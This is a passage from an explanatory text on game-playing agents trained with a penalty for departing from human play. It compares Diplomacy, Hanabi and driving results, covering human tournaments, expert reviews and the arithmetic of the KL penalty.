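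With a perfect model of human play, this would be the ideal agent. But an imitation policy blunders more than good players do, and a best response learns to count on it. Suppose a risky attack gains 20 percentage points if the defender makes the blunder from the earlier example, and loses half a point otherwise. If the defender blunders 5% of the time, the attack gains

0.05 · 20 − 0.95 · 0.5 = 0.53 points

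on average, so BRBot attacks. Against a player who blunders only 1% of the time, the same attack loses 0.30 points. An agent that expects the mix's rate of 0.18% would not try it. It would miss an opportunity against weak players who really do blunder 5% of the time, so BRBot's assumption is not always the worse one.

A best response can also exploit the imitation network's odd reactions to unfamiliar play. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* describes this problem in Hanabi, where human games contain few examples of how to respond to a strange signal, so the network's response is more or less arbitrary. If a strange action happens to make the network play slightly better, reinforcement learning will find and reinforce it, although it may only confuse a person. In that study, the best response trained without the penalty averaged 23.19 points with an imitation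 policy that scored 19.72 with copies of itself. The researchers suspected overfitting because the score was so high for such a weak partner.

Imitation models can have cruder faults too. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, the models of Overcooked players sometimes got stuck repeating one action, such as walking into each other. An agent trained with such a model may spend effort learning to work around a fault that people do not have.

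The Hanabi researchers added the penalty to the best response itself. Their agent, piKL3, learned to choose the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + λ · ln τ(a),

with λ = 0.1 on a scale of 25 points. Its training partner was a stronger model of human play, built with a range of λ values to represent different skill levels, and the finished agent used penalized search during games. Expert players averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and 21.21 with the ordinary best response, over slightly more than 110 games each. They reached a perfect score in 32% of games with piKL3 and 23% with the other agent. Neither difference was conclusive (p = 0.097 and p = 0.058). Among 56 players of mixed skill, the averages were 17.18 and 16.73, which is well within chance. The study could not test the three changes separately, so it offers only modest support for penalizing a best response.

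### Search alone, and search with training

The Diplomacy experiments allow a clearer comparison between using the penalty in search and using it in training. Bakhtin and colleagues found that DiL-piKL hardly improved on ordinary hedge when the networks were trained only on human games, but had a large advantage when the networks came from RL-DiL-piKL.

The value network probably explains much of this. Each human game provides only one final result, which is a very noisy guide to the value of the positions along the way, while self-play can produce as many games as computing power allows. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* compares value networks. Against a population of search agents that chose their orders independently, an agent scored 26% with the RL-DiL-piKL value network and 17% with an improved network trained on imitation play. Against six imitation agents that coordinated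 their orders as if they had talked, the scores were 47% and 45%. The large gain appeared under conditions like those of no-press Diplomacy, where players cannot arrange their orders in advance.

Bakhtin and colleagues also compared complete agents with the same network architecture. They added each agent in turn to a population of eight others and drew all seven players at random for each of 1,000 games. The standard errors are about 1 point.

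| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | 28% |
| Human start, frozen proposals | 20% |
| BRBot | 18% |
| HumanDNVI | 15% |
| HedgeBot (human-trained networks, no penalty) | 14% |
| DORA | 13% |

The population suited Diplodocus because five of the eight agents in it also used DiL-piKL, and one of those had trained by penalized self-play too. BRBot had trained only against a plain imitation policy and never faced one here. Its 18% is therefore a fair measure of how well a best response handles unfamiliar players, but not of whether BRBot had learned its original task.

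Another comparison tracked the agents through training, with the same search settings for all of them so that only their networks differed. Diplodocus-High's score against six HedgeBots rose substantially, while its policy network remained good at predicting human orders in about 630 games not used to train the imitation policy. DORA and HumanDNVI, which trained without the penalty, moved away from human play as training continued and did far worse on both measures.

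The accuracy figures are for the policy network before search. In Diplodocus-High, this network learned to predict policies with λ at 0.01 or 0.1, but in test games the agent chose its orders with λ at 0.0001. The agent's orders may therefore have matched human ones less often than the network's predictions did.

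## How human-regularized agents performed with people

The Diplodocus scores reported so far all come from games with other programs. Bakhtin and colleagues also entered both versions in a tournament with human players. The other two agents in the tournament were BRBot, which learned a best response to the imitation policy, and DORA, which learned without data from human games.

### The tournament

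Each of the 200 games had one agent and six people, and each agent played 50 games. The 62 participants ranged from beginners to experts and came from Diplomacy mailing lists and the website webDiplomacy. They knew that every game included an agent, but not which power it was playing, and all players stayed anonymous until the game ended. Otherwise, the six people could have agreed to attack the agent first.

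The organizers paid people by the hour, not by result, to discourage collusion, so nobody earned more by playing well. Players had five minutes per turn, and games ended at random to keep them to a few hours. Each game had a 20% chance of stopping at the start of each game year from 1909 to 1912, and a 40% chance in 1913. Players knew these odds, and the agents had trained with them.

| Agent | Average score with people | Elo rating | Elo rank | Average score in a pool of agents |
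|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 181 | 1 | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 152 | 3 | 29% |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 119 | 6 | 18% |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | −20 | 32 | 13% |

The margins are one standard error, and the last column repeats the pool scores given earlier for comparison. The 43 ranked players are the four agents and the 39 people who played at least five games. The Elo ratings account for the strength of the opponents and for which power each player had, since some powers start in better positions.

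Both versions of Diplodocus scored nearly twice the 14.3% of an equal share, and they had the two highest averages among the 48 participants with more than two games. One person averaged 35% over two games, and another scored 29% in a single game.

Bakhtin and colleagues conclude only that Diplodocus played at least as well as the experts in this group. The results do not show that it was better than the best human players. A person ranked second, averaging 25% over 13 games with a standard error of 6 points. Diplodocus-High was 5 points ahead of another person, who averaged 22% over 57 games, but the standard error of that difference is also 5 points.

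Diplodocus's lead over BRBot is even less certain, at 3 or 4 points with a standard error of almost 6. A standard error of 4 points over 50 games implies a standard deviation of about 28 points per game, so confirming a real 4-point difference would take roughly 400 games per agent. The difference is much clearer in the pool of agents, but the pool's makeup favored Diplodocus and included no people. BRBot scored 5 points higher with people than in the pool. This could be chance, or the human players, who included beginners, may have made more of the blunders that BRBot had learned to exploit.

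DORA finished 14 points behind Diplodocus-High, about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference, but its score of 13% matched the average for the people. The four agents together averaged about 22%, which left the people an average of 13% each. DORA's rank looks worse partly because that average includes 23 people who played fewer than five games, while the ranking excludes them. DORA could compete with people of mixed ability, but an earlier version had beaten some of the best players at the two-player variant, where it needed no help from anyone.

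The tournament did not isolate the penalty's effect, because it included no agent that had started from human play and then trained without the penalty. The pool comparison included two such agents, and both scored well below Diplodocus.

The contractor running the games also mistakenly ended roughly the first 80, about 40% of the tournament, too early, so more of them finished between 1909 and 1911 than the odds announced to players implied. Bakhtin and colleagues corrected this as soon as they noticed. Early endings favor players who take centers quickly over those who build up slowly, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between Diplodocus and DORA.

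### Three experts review the games

Bakhtin and colleagues also asked three expert Diplomacy players to judge the agents from records of the tournament. Each expert received seven games by each agent, one for each power, with the agents identified only by anonymous labels. No two experts saw the same game.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diplodocus-Low**, strength | Exceptional | Very weak | Very strong |
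| Cooperation | Pretty good | Poor | Good |
| **Diplodocus-High**, strength | Practical but boring | Strong | Generally strong |
| Cooperation | Low | Very strong in one game, self-defeating in others | Good |
| **BRBot**, strength | Better than the average person | Fairly weak | Middling |
| Cooperation | Able to signal, but hyperactive | Poor | Poor |
| **DORA**, strength | Not great | Very weak | Poor |
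| Cooperation | Makes an effort, but misjudges people | Poor | Middling to poor |

The experts then chose the strongest agent, the most human-like one and the one they would most like to cooperate with. They picked a version of Diplodocus every time. Experts 1 and 3 chose Diplodocus-Low as both the strongest agent and the preferred ally, while Expert 2 chose Diplodocus-High for both. Experts 1 and 2 thought Diplodocus-High was the most human-like, and Expert 3 thought Diplodocus-Low was.

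They disagreed most about Diplodocus-Low. Expert 1 admired its efficiency and its recoveries from losing positions, but found it too aggressive at times, particularly as Austria. Expert 2 thought it abandoned its own territory for questionable adventures. In one game, it was playing England and had gone to Portugal while Germany held Edinburgh, one of England's home centers. Both may have fairly described the games they saw. With a standard deviation of 28 points per game, an average over seven games has a standard error of about 11 points, so one expert could easily have seen mostly successes and the other mostly failures.

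The experts agreed more about DORA. Expert 1 thought its signals were good but that it misjudged how people would respond. As Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect that Russia would not attack. Expert 3 said it attacked too many players at once and did not consider that this would turn them against it. These are plausible faults in an agent that had only played with copies of itself. People may retaliate out of spite even when it hurts their own position, and DORA's copies had no reason to do that.

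BRBot instead gave support orders to nearly everyone, which Expert 1 considered no better than signaling to no one. Expert 3 noticed that some of these orders seemed to invite neighbors to take BRBot's own centers. Such orders may have drawn useful reactions from the imitation policy in training, but Bakhtin and colleagues did not test this.

The panel was small, and its members judged the agents from records without playing alongside them for the review. They also compared four programs with one another, so the one they called most human-like might not pass for a person.

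### What "human-compatible" can mean

An agent might be called human-compatible because it predicts what people do, scores well in games with them, or is a good partner. The experts' answers show that an agent can have one of these qualities without another. Expert 1 described Diplodocus-High as "a boring human, but a human nonetheless" and also as the agent they would least like to work with, because it seemed to be "very much in it for itself." Expert 3 preferred Diplodocus-Low partly because some of its moves were stronger than a person's and not what one would expect from a person.

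BRBot scored 23% in games with people, although two of the three experts rated its cooperation as poor. Expert 2 thought it succeeded mostly when its neighbors made severe mistakes. An agent can also predict human orders well and still play weakly, as the imitation policy does.

The tournament directly measured only scores, which are weak evidence of how good an ally a player is because the seven players in a Diplomacy game divide a fixed total. Diplodocus-High averaged 27%, leaving the six people in its games with an average of about 12% each. Testing whether it is a good ally would require comparing how its allies did with how the human players' allies did.

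### Hanabi with human partners

In Hanabi, both players receive the same score, so an agent cannot gain at its partner's expense. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* reports two experiments with people that compared piKL3, which uses a penalized best response, with an agent that uses an ordinary best response to an imitation policy. Both agents had learned from about 240,000 human games on the website BoardGameArena.

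For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 56 testers through Reddit, Twitter, Facebook and online Hanabi communities. Each tester played in random order with both agents and a human expert who had spent more than 500 hours on the game. Testers had no chance to agree on signals with their partners. Random usernames concealed the partners' identities, and the agents waited longer before moves they were less certain about so that their speed would not reveal that they were agents.

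| Testers | With a human expert | With the ordinary best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The other two testers were newcomers. Both agents averaged more points with the testers than the human experts did. However, a pair that loses all its lives scores zero, so the averages are very uncertain. piKL3's 2.6-point advantage over the human experts is only about 1.4 times its standard error, assuming the two averages are independent.

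Pairs of human experts did much better than experts paired with either agent. The researchers explain that the expert community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions. Experts also tend to play on sites other than BoardGameArena, so the training data contained relatively few of their games. When an expert played with a beginner, the pair averaged only 9.12 points. The beginners' lack of skill must explain some of this, but the low score suggests that people can also fail with partners who don't know their conventions. Hanabi players use different conventions, and an agent will probably work best with people whose play resembles its training data.

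In the second experiment, expert players alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games, knowing which one they had each time. They earned 60 cents per point and averaged 22.23 points with piKL3, compared with 19.29 in the first experiment. Players may have scored higher because they had time to learn the agent's habits, in which case they did part of the adapting. The average with the ordinary best response was also higher, at 21.21, so the difference between the agents was small in both experiments.

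Prediction accuracy and game scores can diverge even more in tests with artificial partners. In the Hanabi benchmark by Dizdarević and colleagues, agents play with programs that stand in for people and are also tested on predicting human moves, with a lower loss meaning better predictions. A loss of 0.86, for example, means that the agent gave people's actual moves a geometric average probability of about 42%.

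| Agent for two players | Human games used | Score with the stand-ins | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Best response to imitation | 1,858 | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Self-play with the penalty | 1,858 | 12.76 | 0.96 |
| Imitation | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0.86 |

The agent that predicted people best scored worst, mainly because it often lost all its lives. The best response scored well but gave many human moves almost no probability. Self-play with the penalty predicted people nearly as well as imitation and scored far higher. However, it scored more than 8 points below off-belief learning, which used no human games.

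The penalty worked much better with more data. The stand-ins were themselves trained through penalized self-play, with an anchor that had learned from 101,096 two-player games. Before self-play, the two imitation policies scored zero in 11% and 18% of games with copies of themselves. Afterwards they scored zero in at most 0.1% of games, and their average scores rose by 3 and 4 points to about 23, but their accuracy in predicting people fell by 3 and 8 percentage points, to 63% for both. Dizdarević and colleagues also found that starting from imitation and then training without the penalty produced policies that were weak, incompatible with people, or both.

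Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) point out in *The Convention Gap* that people have preferred rule-based Hanabi agents even when learning agents scored about the same. They propose a way to detect whether a partner's choices convey anything beyond the literal content of the hints. For each card played, the method calculates the exact probability that it would fail, given only the hints and the visible cards. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the share of played cards that failed. If players use only what they have seen and been told, a gap that persists over many fairly shuffled games indicates that the partner's choices conveyed something more. The size of the gap does not measure how much they conveyed, and the gap alone does not prove that the player used the information.

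The gap was 26.2 percentage points in games between people, 16.4 points when people played with AI partners, and −0.6 points when rule-based agents played with one another. People played cards that looked about equally risky with each of three agents, with an expected failure rate of 38% to 41%. But 34.4% of these cards failed with the agent that did not reason about intent when choosing hints, compared with 14.4% with the best of the others. None of the agents in these human games was trained with a penalty for departing from human play, but the same test could show whether the choices of agents trained that way carry information beyond the literal hints.

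### Driving among recorded cars

Drivers also depend on conventions, such as which side of the road to use and who yields. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained simulated cars by self-play, rewarding them only for reaching their destinations. They added a KL penalty for departing from an imitation policy trained on just 30 minutes of human driving.

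No live human drivers took part in the tests. The agent either controlled every car in the scene or controlled one car while the others followed recordings of real traffic. The table covers 10,000 scenes not used in training.

| Agent | Collisions when it controls every car | Collisions among recorded cars | Reached destination among recorded cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |
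| Self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |

Like DORA, the ordinary self-play agent did well with copies of itself but poorly with others. Its collision rate tripled among recorded cars, and the penalty cut that rate almost in half. The imitation agent had a similar collision rate, but it also drove off the road 19% of the time, which removed its car from the scene before it could hit anything.

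The averages understate the penalty's effect on coordination, because more than 70% of the cars' paths in the data never crossed another car's. On the training scenes where paths did cross, the ordinary agent collided 40% to 65% of the time. The penalized agent's collision rate was only 5 to 8 percentage points higher than when it drove with copies of itself. Cornelisse and Vinitsky watched 50 scenes and concluded that the penalized agent kept more distance from other cars and anticipated them better.

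Recorded cars are imperfect stand-ins for drivers because they cannot react. If the agent stops unexpectedly, a recorded car will drive into it. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, a 2026 successor, therefore separately counts the collisions that the agent causes. It uses 20 billion steps of self-play, compared with the 140 million it reports for the earlier study.

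| Agent | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Completed without collision or leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |

With 30 minutes of data, the penalty reduced at-fault collisions by two-thirds, but the cars left the road more often, so the share of fully successful drives hardly changed. The remaining at-fault collisions were less severe, with 2.0% involving a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% without the penalty. The penalized cars also yielded more at intersections and took about 6.4 seconds per scene instead of 3.8. On 200 especially hard scenes, their at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.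 The study also tested agents with simple rule-based cars that can react, but not with people.

Surprisingly, 30 minutes of driving was enough when 1,858 games of Hanabi were not. The driving contains about 18,000 decisions, at ten per second, while the Hanabi games contain more than 120,000. Hanabi signals are probably harder to learn because their meaning depends on the whole game so far, whereas a few seconds of driving already show lane choice, speed and following distance. The driving tests may also be easier, since most cars in them need little coordination.

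*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a large pretrained traffic model as the anchor instead of a small imitation policy. Realism, a score for how closely the simulated traffic matches recorded human driving, was 0.710 for ordinary self-play, 0.716 with Cornelisse and Vinitsky's method and 0.741 with SPACeR. The anchor scored 0.766, but SPACeR's agents were about 50 times smaller and ran about ten times faster. A much weaker anchor, which scored 0.636, still produced agents that scored 0.732.

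Chang and colleagues warn that realism is not the same as good driving. In one scene, the recorded driver turned into a parking lot while their agent continued safely along the road, but the agent scored low for not making the turn. In the 2026 study, the imitation model also scored higher on realism than the penalized agents (0.755 versus 0.725) but caused more than twice as many collisions.

An anchor policy trained on people in one place can also help in a place with different conventions. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) started with a policy that imitated drivers in Boston. They trained it by self-play on a map of Singapore, where people drive on the left, and used a KL penalty to keep it close to the Boston policy. Its success rate in Singapore rose from 42% to over 90%, and its realism from 0.679 to about 0.765,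 without any recordings of Singapore drivers in training. However, the map included the direction of traffic, so the agents did not have to work out the local convention from other drivers. A Diplomacy board does not show conventions such as which of two allies should enter Munich.

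## What was new in the regularized agent's play

Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player, remembers Diplodocus finding new ways to play, even though it was penalized for departing from human play. His account is one of 26 stories in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) about AI systems that surprised the people around them.

### An expert player's account

People usually play Germany mainly with armies. Diplodocus built mostly fleets in the early game and sent them to Scandinavia. Fleets cannot enter inland provinces, so they did little to protect Germany from France. Zijlstra calls the plan all-or-nothing but extremely effective. France had a window to attack, but most French players did not use it because they did not see a fleet-heavy Germany as a threat.

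In one game as England, Diplodocus abandoned its entire homeland. A power can build new units only in its home centers, so Diplodocus could no longer replace its losses. It later retook its homeland and finished in a very strong position. Zijlstra presents this as an extreme example of how Diplodocus often left areas that people consider vital and pushed into others that were easier to defend.

In another game, Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into an Austrian home center early, which no-press players often treat as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly supported Austrian units in holding their provinces, although this had no tactical purpose. Zijlstra read these moves as an offer to work together. He accepted, left himself a little open, and immediately suffered a crippling attack.

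These games changed how Zijlstra plays. When he is under attack, he now pushes for safe areas, mainly Scandinavia and Iberia, whereas he used to put his home centers first. He says this worked well and helped him match the agent's results for a long time in one tournament. As Germany, he tries to ally with France early so that he can go for those areas from the start.

Zijlstra still avoids the full German opening because it depends entirely on one alliance. Experienced players learn to wait and see who is friendly before choosing an ally, which gives steadier results. He suspects that experts, himself included, would raise their average score by copying Diplodocus, but he says, "I hate the idea that I could be throwing away a game" that might otherwise go well.

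Dharna and colleagues explain the difference by noting that reinforcement learning favors a high average, while people give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Zijlstra's caution may still be sensible for a player who needs consistent results over several games. One of the experts who reviewed the tournament for Bakhtin and colleagues thought Diplodocus-Low took too many risks for tournament play, because it maximized its score in each game separately.

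Zijlstra's stories are recollections, and he gives no counts. Dharna and colleagues had publicly asked for cases in which AI surprised its creators, so uneventful games were unlikely to appear. Zijlstra also worked on Cicero, Meta's later agent for Diplomacy with messages. His account came out four years after the tournament, but he had followed the games closely at the time. Hood (2022), in *Zijlstra in Ridiculous Dip Game*, describes a video series in which Zijlstra and Marcus Edholm commented on the games, including one that Zijlstra had played as England.

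Zijlstra's description of the German opening may be based on only a few games. Each version of Diplodocus played 50 tournament games, or about seven as Germany if it played each power equally often. He mentions playing the agent in more than one tournament, though, so he may have seen more games.

The expert panel's comments are better evidence that the play was novel than that it was successful. One expert noted that Diplodocus-High, playing Austria, moved into Scandinavia on its way to 18 centers, and remarked that there could not be much training data for that. Another wrote that Diplodocus-Low's adventures away from home sometimes worked but generally failed. The retaking of the English homeland may be an exception.

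In a comment on a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, one of Cicero's developers wrote that the tournament games are on view at webDiplomacy and that the team had released its code and models. Anyone could check how new the play was by counting how often Germany built fleets and how often France attacked, and by calculating the probability an imitation policy assigns to each set of orders.

### What the penalty charges for an unusual action

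If people choose an action a with probability τ(a), an agent that always chooses it pays a penalty of

λ · ln(1/τ(a)).

The penalty for a one-in-a-million action is 13.8λ. At λ = 0.0001, the weight Diplodocus used for its own orders after the first turn, the penalty is 0.0014 of a game. At λ = 0.1, it is 1.38, more than the whole game is worth. The table gives the penalty in percentage points of the final score.

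| How often people choose the action | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 times | 0.02 | 2.3 | 23 |
| Once in 1,000 times | 0.07 | 6.9 | 69 |
| Once in a million times | 0.14 | 13.8 | 138 |
| Once in a billion times | 0.21 | 20.7 | 207 |

At the lowest weight, the penalty could hardly have discouraged any of the play Zijlstra describes. A penalty of 0.14 points is about a thirtieth of the standard error on Diplodocus's average score in the tournament.

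The table even overstates the disadvantage of unusual actions, because common actions are also penalized. An action contains orders for all of a player's units, so even the most common action can be rare. If a player has ten units and people give each one its most common order 60% of the time, independently of the others, the most common action has a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about one in 165. The penalty for always choosing it is 5.1λ. The penalty for always choosing a one-in-a-million action is only 8.7λ larger.

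Diplodocus chose its first-turn orders at a higher weight, λ = 0.01. An opening to which the human model gave a one-in-a-million probability therefore carried a penalty of 13.8 points, nearly the score each power would get from an equal split. This penalty did not prevent Diplodocus from playing a naval Germany, because powers build their first new units at the end of the first year, when the lower weight applied.

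The penalty may have discouraged long, unusual plans more than these figures suggest. Diplodocus judged positions with a value network trained on a mix of players, some with λ = 0.1, who almost never give rare orders. Suppose a plan needs very rare orders on each of the next five turns, and on each turn there is an even chance that the player is of this kind. In training, the player would complete the plan only 1/2⁵ of the time, or about 3%. The network would then undervalue the plan, even though the finished agent would follow it on every turn. The size of this effect in practice is unknown, but it would be smaller for a plan like leaving England if each step already looked good on its own.

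### Actions that never reach the search

The search can choose only from its list of candidate actions, however small the penalty is. In test games, Bakhtin and colleagues gave it up to 30 actions for each player, chosen as the most likely by the policy network. That network began as a copy of the imitation policy. Self-play then trained it on the results of the search, so the network could move away from human play, but only through actions it had already proposed.

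In training, Diplodocus sampled candidate actions the same way as DORA, which drew 250 actions and kept the 50 most probable. If Diplodocus also drew 250, an action with a probability of one in a thousand would be drawn in about 22% of positions, and an action with a probability of one in a million in about one position in 4,000. Diplodocus would still drop a drawn action if the draws included 50 more probable ones.

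Training can get around this when each part of a new idea helps by itself. Suppose a good action combines three unusual orders, each with a probability of 1 in 100, so the whole action has a probability of about one in a million. If each order helps a little on its own, the network will learn to propose each one more often. Once their probabilities reach 1 in 10, the full combination has a probability of one in a thousand and will soon appear among the candidates. If the three orders are useful only together, training has nothing to reinforce until all three appear in the same action. This is common in Diplomacy because of support orders.

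Diplodocus also trained without double oracle, which DORA used to look for such actions outside the network's proposals. DORA's results in the two-player game show that even a well-trained network misses some good actions. When Bakhtin and colleagues played two copies of the same model against each other and let one use double oracle during the game, that copy scored 59% when it searched local changes to existing actions and 48% when it tried random ones. Double oracle also made the final agent slightly harder to exploit, reducing the best exploiter's win rate from 90.5% to 85.8%. These networks were trained without human games, so the figures may not apply to a network that starts with a good model of human play.

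A missing action can also distort the agent's other choices. In the French attack on Austria described earlier, once DORA's candidate actions included the best Austrian reply, it lowered its estimate of France's position and became less likely to move another army into the province that the exposed army needed for its retreat. Diplodocus's search could similarly miss an opponent's best reply, and then pass over a new idea or overrate it.

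Zijlstra's examples mostly consist of orders that the list would easily have included. When Germany has two builds and all three home centers are free, it can use both in only eight ways, because Berlin and Kiel can each produce an army or a fleet and Munich only an army. A list of thirty candidates has room for all eight. Leaving England also takes only ordinary moves. The play seemed strange to people because the agent chose these orders turn after turn, in positions where a human player would have gone home to defend.

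### New strategies and new conventions

Some new ideas work against people as they already play, while others work only if the other players adopt them too. Let S(x, y) be the average score of one player who uses policy x when the other six use policy y, averaged over the seven powers. Let h be the way people play now. A policy n is a new strategy if

S(n, h) > S(h, h),

so a single player can profit from it immediately. A policy c is a new convention if

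S(c, h) < S(h, h) and S(c, c) > S(h, c).

It loses while the others keep to human play, but becomes the better choice once they have all switched.

At Munich, Austria earns more with a human Italy by always supporting it than by imitating human players, so always supporting is an improved strategy. Always moving earns less than either, though it would earn the most if Italy learned to support Austria every time, which would require a new convention.

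DORA's play fits the definition of a new convention if SearchBot is treated as a substitute for human players. DORA scored less than an equal share among SearchBots, but a lone SearchBot did far worse among DORAs. Diplodocus scored nearly twice an equal share with people, so its play as a whole succeeded without people having to change theirs. Better tactics alone could explain that score, so individual cases are needed to show whether its play contained new ideas.

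In two-player zero-sum games, a player can use a new idea without waiting for a partner to adopt it. Dharna and colleagues describe how Libratus, an earlier poker program by Brown and Sandholm, sometimes bet around $10,000 when the pot held only $100 or $200. Strong players had largely ignored such bets because they associated them with bad play. Professionals now use them more often.

Zijlstra's preference for safe areas passes the same test, since he adopted it by himself and reports good results against players who had not changed. England's abandonment of its homeland also required no partner. Supply centers count equally towards the score wherever they are, so a power can do well in Iberia after losing London, as long as it survives without new units. England's return did depend on its homeland being weakly defended by then, and another opponent might have defended it better.

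The Italian attack on Zijlstra relied on an existing convention. The supports worked as a signal because he already knew what they usually mean, and one of the tournament experts also thought that Diplodocus-Low signaled alliances in very human ways, with builds and support orders. The attack that followed worked against a person who trusted the signal. It may not have been planned from the start, since Diplodocus ran a new search every turn, and another expert complained that it seemed to reconsider its alliances each time. If many players used these signals shortly before attacking, people would stop trusting them, and both the signals and the trick would lose their value.

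The German opening is harder to classify. It pays against people as they are, according to Zijlstra, but only because of how France reacts. With invented numbers, suppose it earns Germany 35% of the game if France leaves it alone and 5% if France attacks, while a safer opening earns 20% either way. If France attacks with probability q, the naval opening averages

35 · (1 − q) + 5 · q = 35 − 30q percent.

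It is better than the safe opening when q is below one half. If 30% of French players attack, it averages 26%, though nearly one game in three goes very badly.

As the opening becomes familiar, French players may realize that it leaves Germany exposed and attack more often, and it would then stop working. But they might also take the fleets as a promise of peace, since fleets cannot move into inland France, and playing a naval Germany could become a standard way to propose an alliance. Zijlstra says that playing the opening was a strong way to pitch the alliance it depended on, so it was already something like a convention.

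The human anchor may have helped Diplodocus find this opening. If attacking Germany is France's best reply, a search that models every player as caring only about the score will predict the attack and value the opening at 5% in this example. Diplodocus modeled some players as following human habits even when this lowered their score, so it could exploit their reluctance to attack. But its predictions of France's moves may have been rough, because the human games probably contained few examples of Germany playing a naval strategy.

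### Better conventions that people do not play

A more serious objection to the human anchor is that people may have settled on a poor convention. An agent that expects them to keep following it has no reason to propose a better one, even if everyone would gain by switching. In Diplomacy, however, the players cannot all gain, because they divide a fixed total. A new convention can help two allies, or certain powers, only at the expense of the others.

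The objection has more force in a fully cooperative game like Hanabi. In the Hanabi benchmark, Dizdarević and colleagues found that policies trained with a stronger penalty tended to converge on the same strategies, close to those in the human games. The human conventions do not seem to have lowered scores much. The penalized policies that served as stand-ins for people averaged about 23 points out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves, compared with just over 24 for the best agents trained without human games. This comparison is rough because the programs differ in other ways, and the gap could be larger in other games. Dizdarević and colleagues also suspect that too strong a penalty could prevent a policy from generalizing.

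Even when a better convention exists, one agent playing with six people cannot impose it. Suppose two allies each score 2 points if both follow the old plan, 3 if both follow a new one, and nothing if they follow different plans. If a share q of possible allies use the new plan, proposing it scores 3q on average, while the old plan scores 2(1 − q). The new plan does better only if q is above 40%, and q is zero when the agent is the first to try it.

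Repeated games with the same people could change this. If a partner learned the new plan after three failed attempts, the agent would have lost 6 points, which it would recover after six successful games at 1 point each. Diplodocus could not plan to accept early losses for later gains, because its training counted only the score of the current game. Tournament play was also anonymous, so its opponents could not recognize it the next time. An agent that filled many seats, or always played with the same group, would have a better chance of changing how people play.

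People can also reach a new convention gradually if each step benefits the player who takes it, even when no one else changes. If other players follow Zijlstra and defend Scandinavia before their home centers, their neighbors will have to adjust, and the usual way of playing those positions may change without anyone proposing it. The two powers at Munich could not reverse their convention this way, because both would have to switch at once.

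## Diplomacy with conversation

In full-press Diplomacy, Austria and Italy can use a single message to settle which of them enters Munich, provided they understand each other. Self-play gives an agent no reason to learn a language that people understand, because a language is a convention. If two agents have ten signals and need to tell ten plans apart, there are 10! (about 3.6 million) ways to match signals to plans, and each works perfectly between agents that share it. An agent can learn which one English speakers use only from records of human conversation.

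Cicero, Meta's agent for the full game, learned its English entirely from text that people had written. Bakhtin and colleagues, who described it in *Science* in 2022, used self-play only to train its judgment of positions and orders. The agents exchanged no messages in those training games, because simulating conversations would have taken an enormous amount of computation. The part of Cicero that wrote messages was never trained with a reward, so its language could not drift away from human English.

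Leaving out the messages creates another problem, because private agreements affect what people do. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore replaced the seven players' separate anchor policies with a single one that covers everyone's orders together. For a combination of orders a, self-play trained the agent towards

p(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp( Σ Qᵢ(aᵢ)/λ ),

where τ(a) is the probability that people would play the whole combination, Qᵢ(aᵢ) is the value to player i of their own orders, and λ is 0.03. Suppose Austria and Italy each enter Munich half the time, but their orders match in 90% of games because they talk first. Two separate policies would produce matching orders only half the time. The joint policy reproduces the 90% without seeing any messages.

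### Forecasts that depend on the conversation

In actual games, Cicero's anchor policy is an imitation policy that predicts the players' orders from the board, their recent orders and all the messages that one player has sent and received. If Italy promises to support Austria's move to Munich, the predicted probability of that support rises, and moving there becomes more valuable to Austria.

People lie, and an imitation policy is easy to fool. In human games, players who exchange many friendly messages also tend to treat each other well, so the policy associates frequent messages with friendship. When Bakhtin and colleagues tested agents against six players that relied on imitation, an agent's score rose almost steadily with the number of messages it sent, and the content of the messages made no visible difference. Against copies of Cicero, sending more messages had almost no effect on the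 score.

Cicero is harder to fool because it runs a piKL search on top of the imitation policy. It has no separate test for lies during play. The search weighs how often people keep such a promise against what the player would gain by breaking it. For example, suppose Italy promises to stay out of Trieste. The anchor gives a 10% chance that Italy will break its word, but taking Trieste would gain Italy 5 percentage points of the final score. Cicero assumes that each player's penalty weight is equally likely to be any of six values between 0.001 and 0.3. An Italy with the highest weight attacks 12% of the time, and one with the lowest almost always does. The average over all six is about 60%. (Cicero also raises the weights in volatile positions, which would bring this figure down.)

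Because conversations are private, Cicero runs a separate search with each of the other players. In a single search with all seven, France could adjust its orders to a deal that only Austria and Italy had discussed. Cicero then combines the six forecasts, allowing for deals among the others that it cannot see, and chooses the action with the highest value of

u(a) + λ · ln τ(a), with λ = 0.003.

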